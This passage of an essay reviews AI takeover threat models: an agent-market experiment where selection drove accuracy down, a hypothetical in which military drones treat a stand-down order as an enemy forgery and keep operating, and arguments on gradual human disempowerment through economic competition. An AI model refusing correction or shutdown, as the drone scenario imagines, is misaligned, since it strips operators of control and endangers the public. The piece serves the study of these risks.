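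Over ten runs, average accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Short answers cost less, and the agents that survived had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", which stopped them from working through the problem. Nobody had told the agents about the payments or that they could go bankrupt, so they couldn't have been scheming. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy didn't fall, so the collapse was caused by selection rather than copying. In a second market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94%.

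This supports Müller and colleagues on one point, because a harmful trait that nobody asked for spread within 25 rounds. But the trait was getting sums wrong, which is very different from resisting control. The researchers also wrote the market's rules and did the copying, so Boudry could fairly call this domestication done badly. Pilgrim and colleagues note that bad agents are less likely to succeed where somebody checks their answers.

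If AI did evolve in the wild, it would still have to escape correction to become uncontrollable. But it could do so without strategy, hostile aims or much intelligence, which are what most tests of AI models check for.

### Whether the steps have to come in order

Winfield's chain has a fixed order, but the necessary conditions on most of the other lists can usually be met in any order. One exception is that an AI that wanted to outlive humanity would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone. The order in which the conditions are met affects how much warning people get.

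Accounts of AI takeover usually put escape before physical power. The AI slips away from its operators, hides, and then gathers money and weapons while people still have a chance to find it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how governments might hand over the weapons first. A government now relies on soldiers and police officers who can refuse an order, or stand aside when people revolt. Automated forces would remove that check. Here is a hypothetical case:

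1. A country's rival deploys autonomous drones, so the country buys its own and puts officers in charge of them.
2. The drones react faster than the officers can, so the officers stop approving each target and start approving whole missions.
3. The system works well and costs less than soldiers. The government extends it to border guards and riot police, and disbands most of the human units.
4. Years later, a software update introduces a fault. When the officers order the drones to stand down, the system classifies the order as an enemy forgery and carries on.

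Until the update, the AI does only what its owners want, without deceiving anyone or escaping. After the update, it can no longer be corrected, and it already has an army. It only has to ignore an order to reach this position, while Karnofsky's AI would need money, helpers and a secret base.

This AI might not keep control for long, because the drones need fuel, ammunition and repairs, and people could stop supplying them. A physical off switch, which some participants in RAND's exercises recommended, might end the crisis in minutes. But the AI could still do enormous damage before it ran out of supplies.

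The case also shows a weakness in waiting for signs of escape. An alarm that detected disobedience would go off only after the operators had given the AI the weapons. Governments would have to decide how much military force to put under an AI's control while it was still obeying its operators, when the decision looks least urgent. The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command would have a human officer in charge, which puts it much closer to the beginning of this scenario than to the end.

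Even if the automated forces never malfunctioned, a ruler could use them to take power away from most people. This would be tyranny by a person who still controlled the AI.

### Whether slow routes leave time to correct course

The usual reply is that slow changes give people time to notice and object. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for leaving this out. In their scenarios, each change reinforces the next and people mostly look on, but real people organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier generations. Jedlička also doubts that the same changes would happen everywhere,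 since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently.

This is a good reason to doubt that people would slide smoothly into powerlessness. It is weaker evidence that their resistance would succeed, because the loom-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Resistance could also make matters worse. Jedlička expects major social conflict, possibly before advanced AI arrives, and in Kasirzadeh's scenario that conflict would further disrupt an already weakened society.

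Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition might keep people from stopping even if they see the problem. Suppose that firms which leave their decisions to AI start with a tenth of the economy and grow by 20% a year, while firms that keep people in charge grow by 5%. The AI-run firms would make up half of the economy after about 16 years and 90% after 33. This would happen even if no manager changed their mind about the value of human judgment, and even though the firms that keep people in charge would grow every year.

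A law that applied to every firm in a country would remove this disadvantage, much as safety laws stop factories from competing by endangering their workers. But countries also compete, and no government can impose such a law on its rivals. If some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps unless countries coordinate. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

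The growth rates in that example are invented, and AI-run firms might not outperform careful ones by nearly as much, especially if their mistakes are expensive. Companies can also pause despite competition, as OpenAI did when it held back its largest planned training run after the Hugging Face intrusion. But that was one company reacting to an embarrassing incident, and gradual disempowerment might never produce such an incident. By the time most people felt its effects, governments might no longer need their taxes, labour or obedience.
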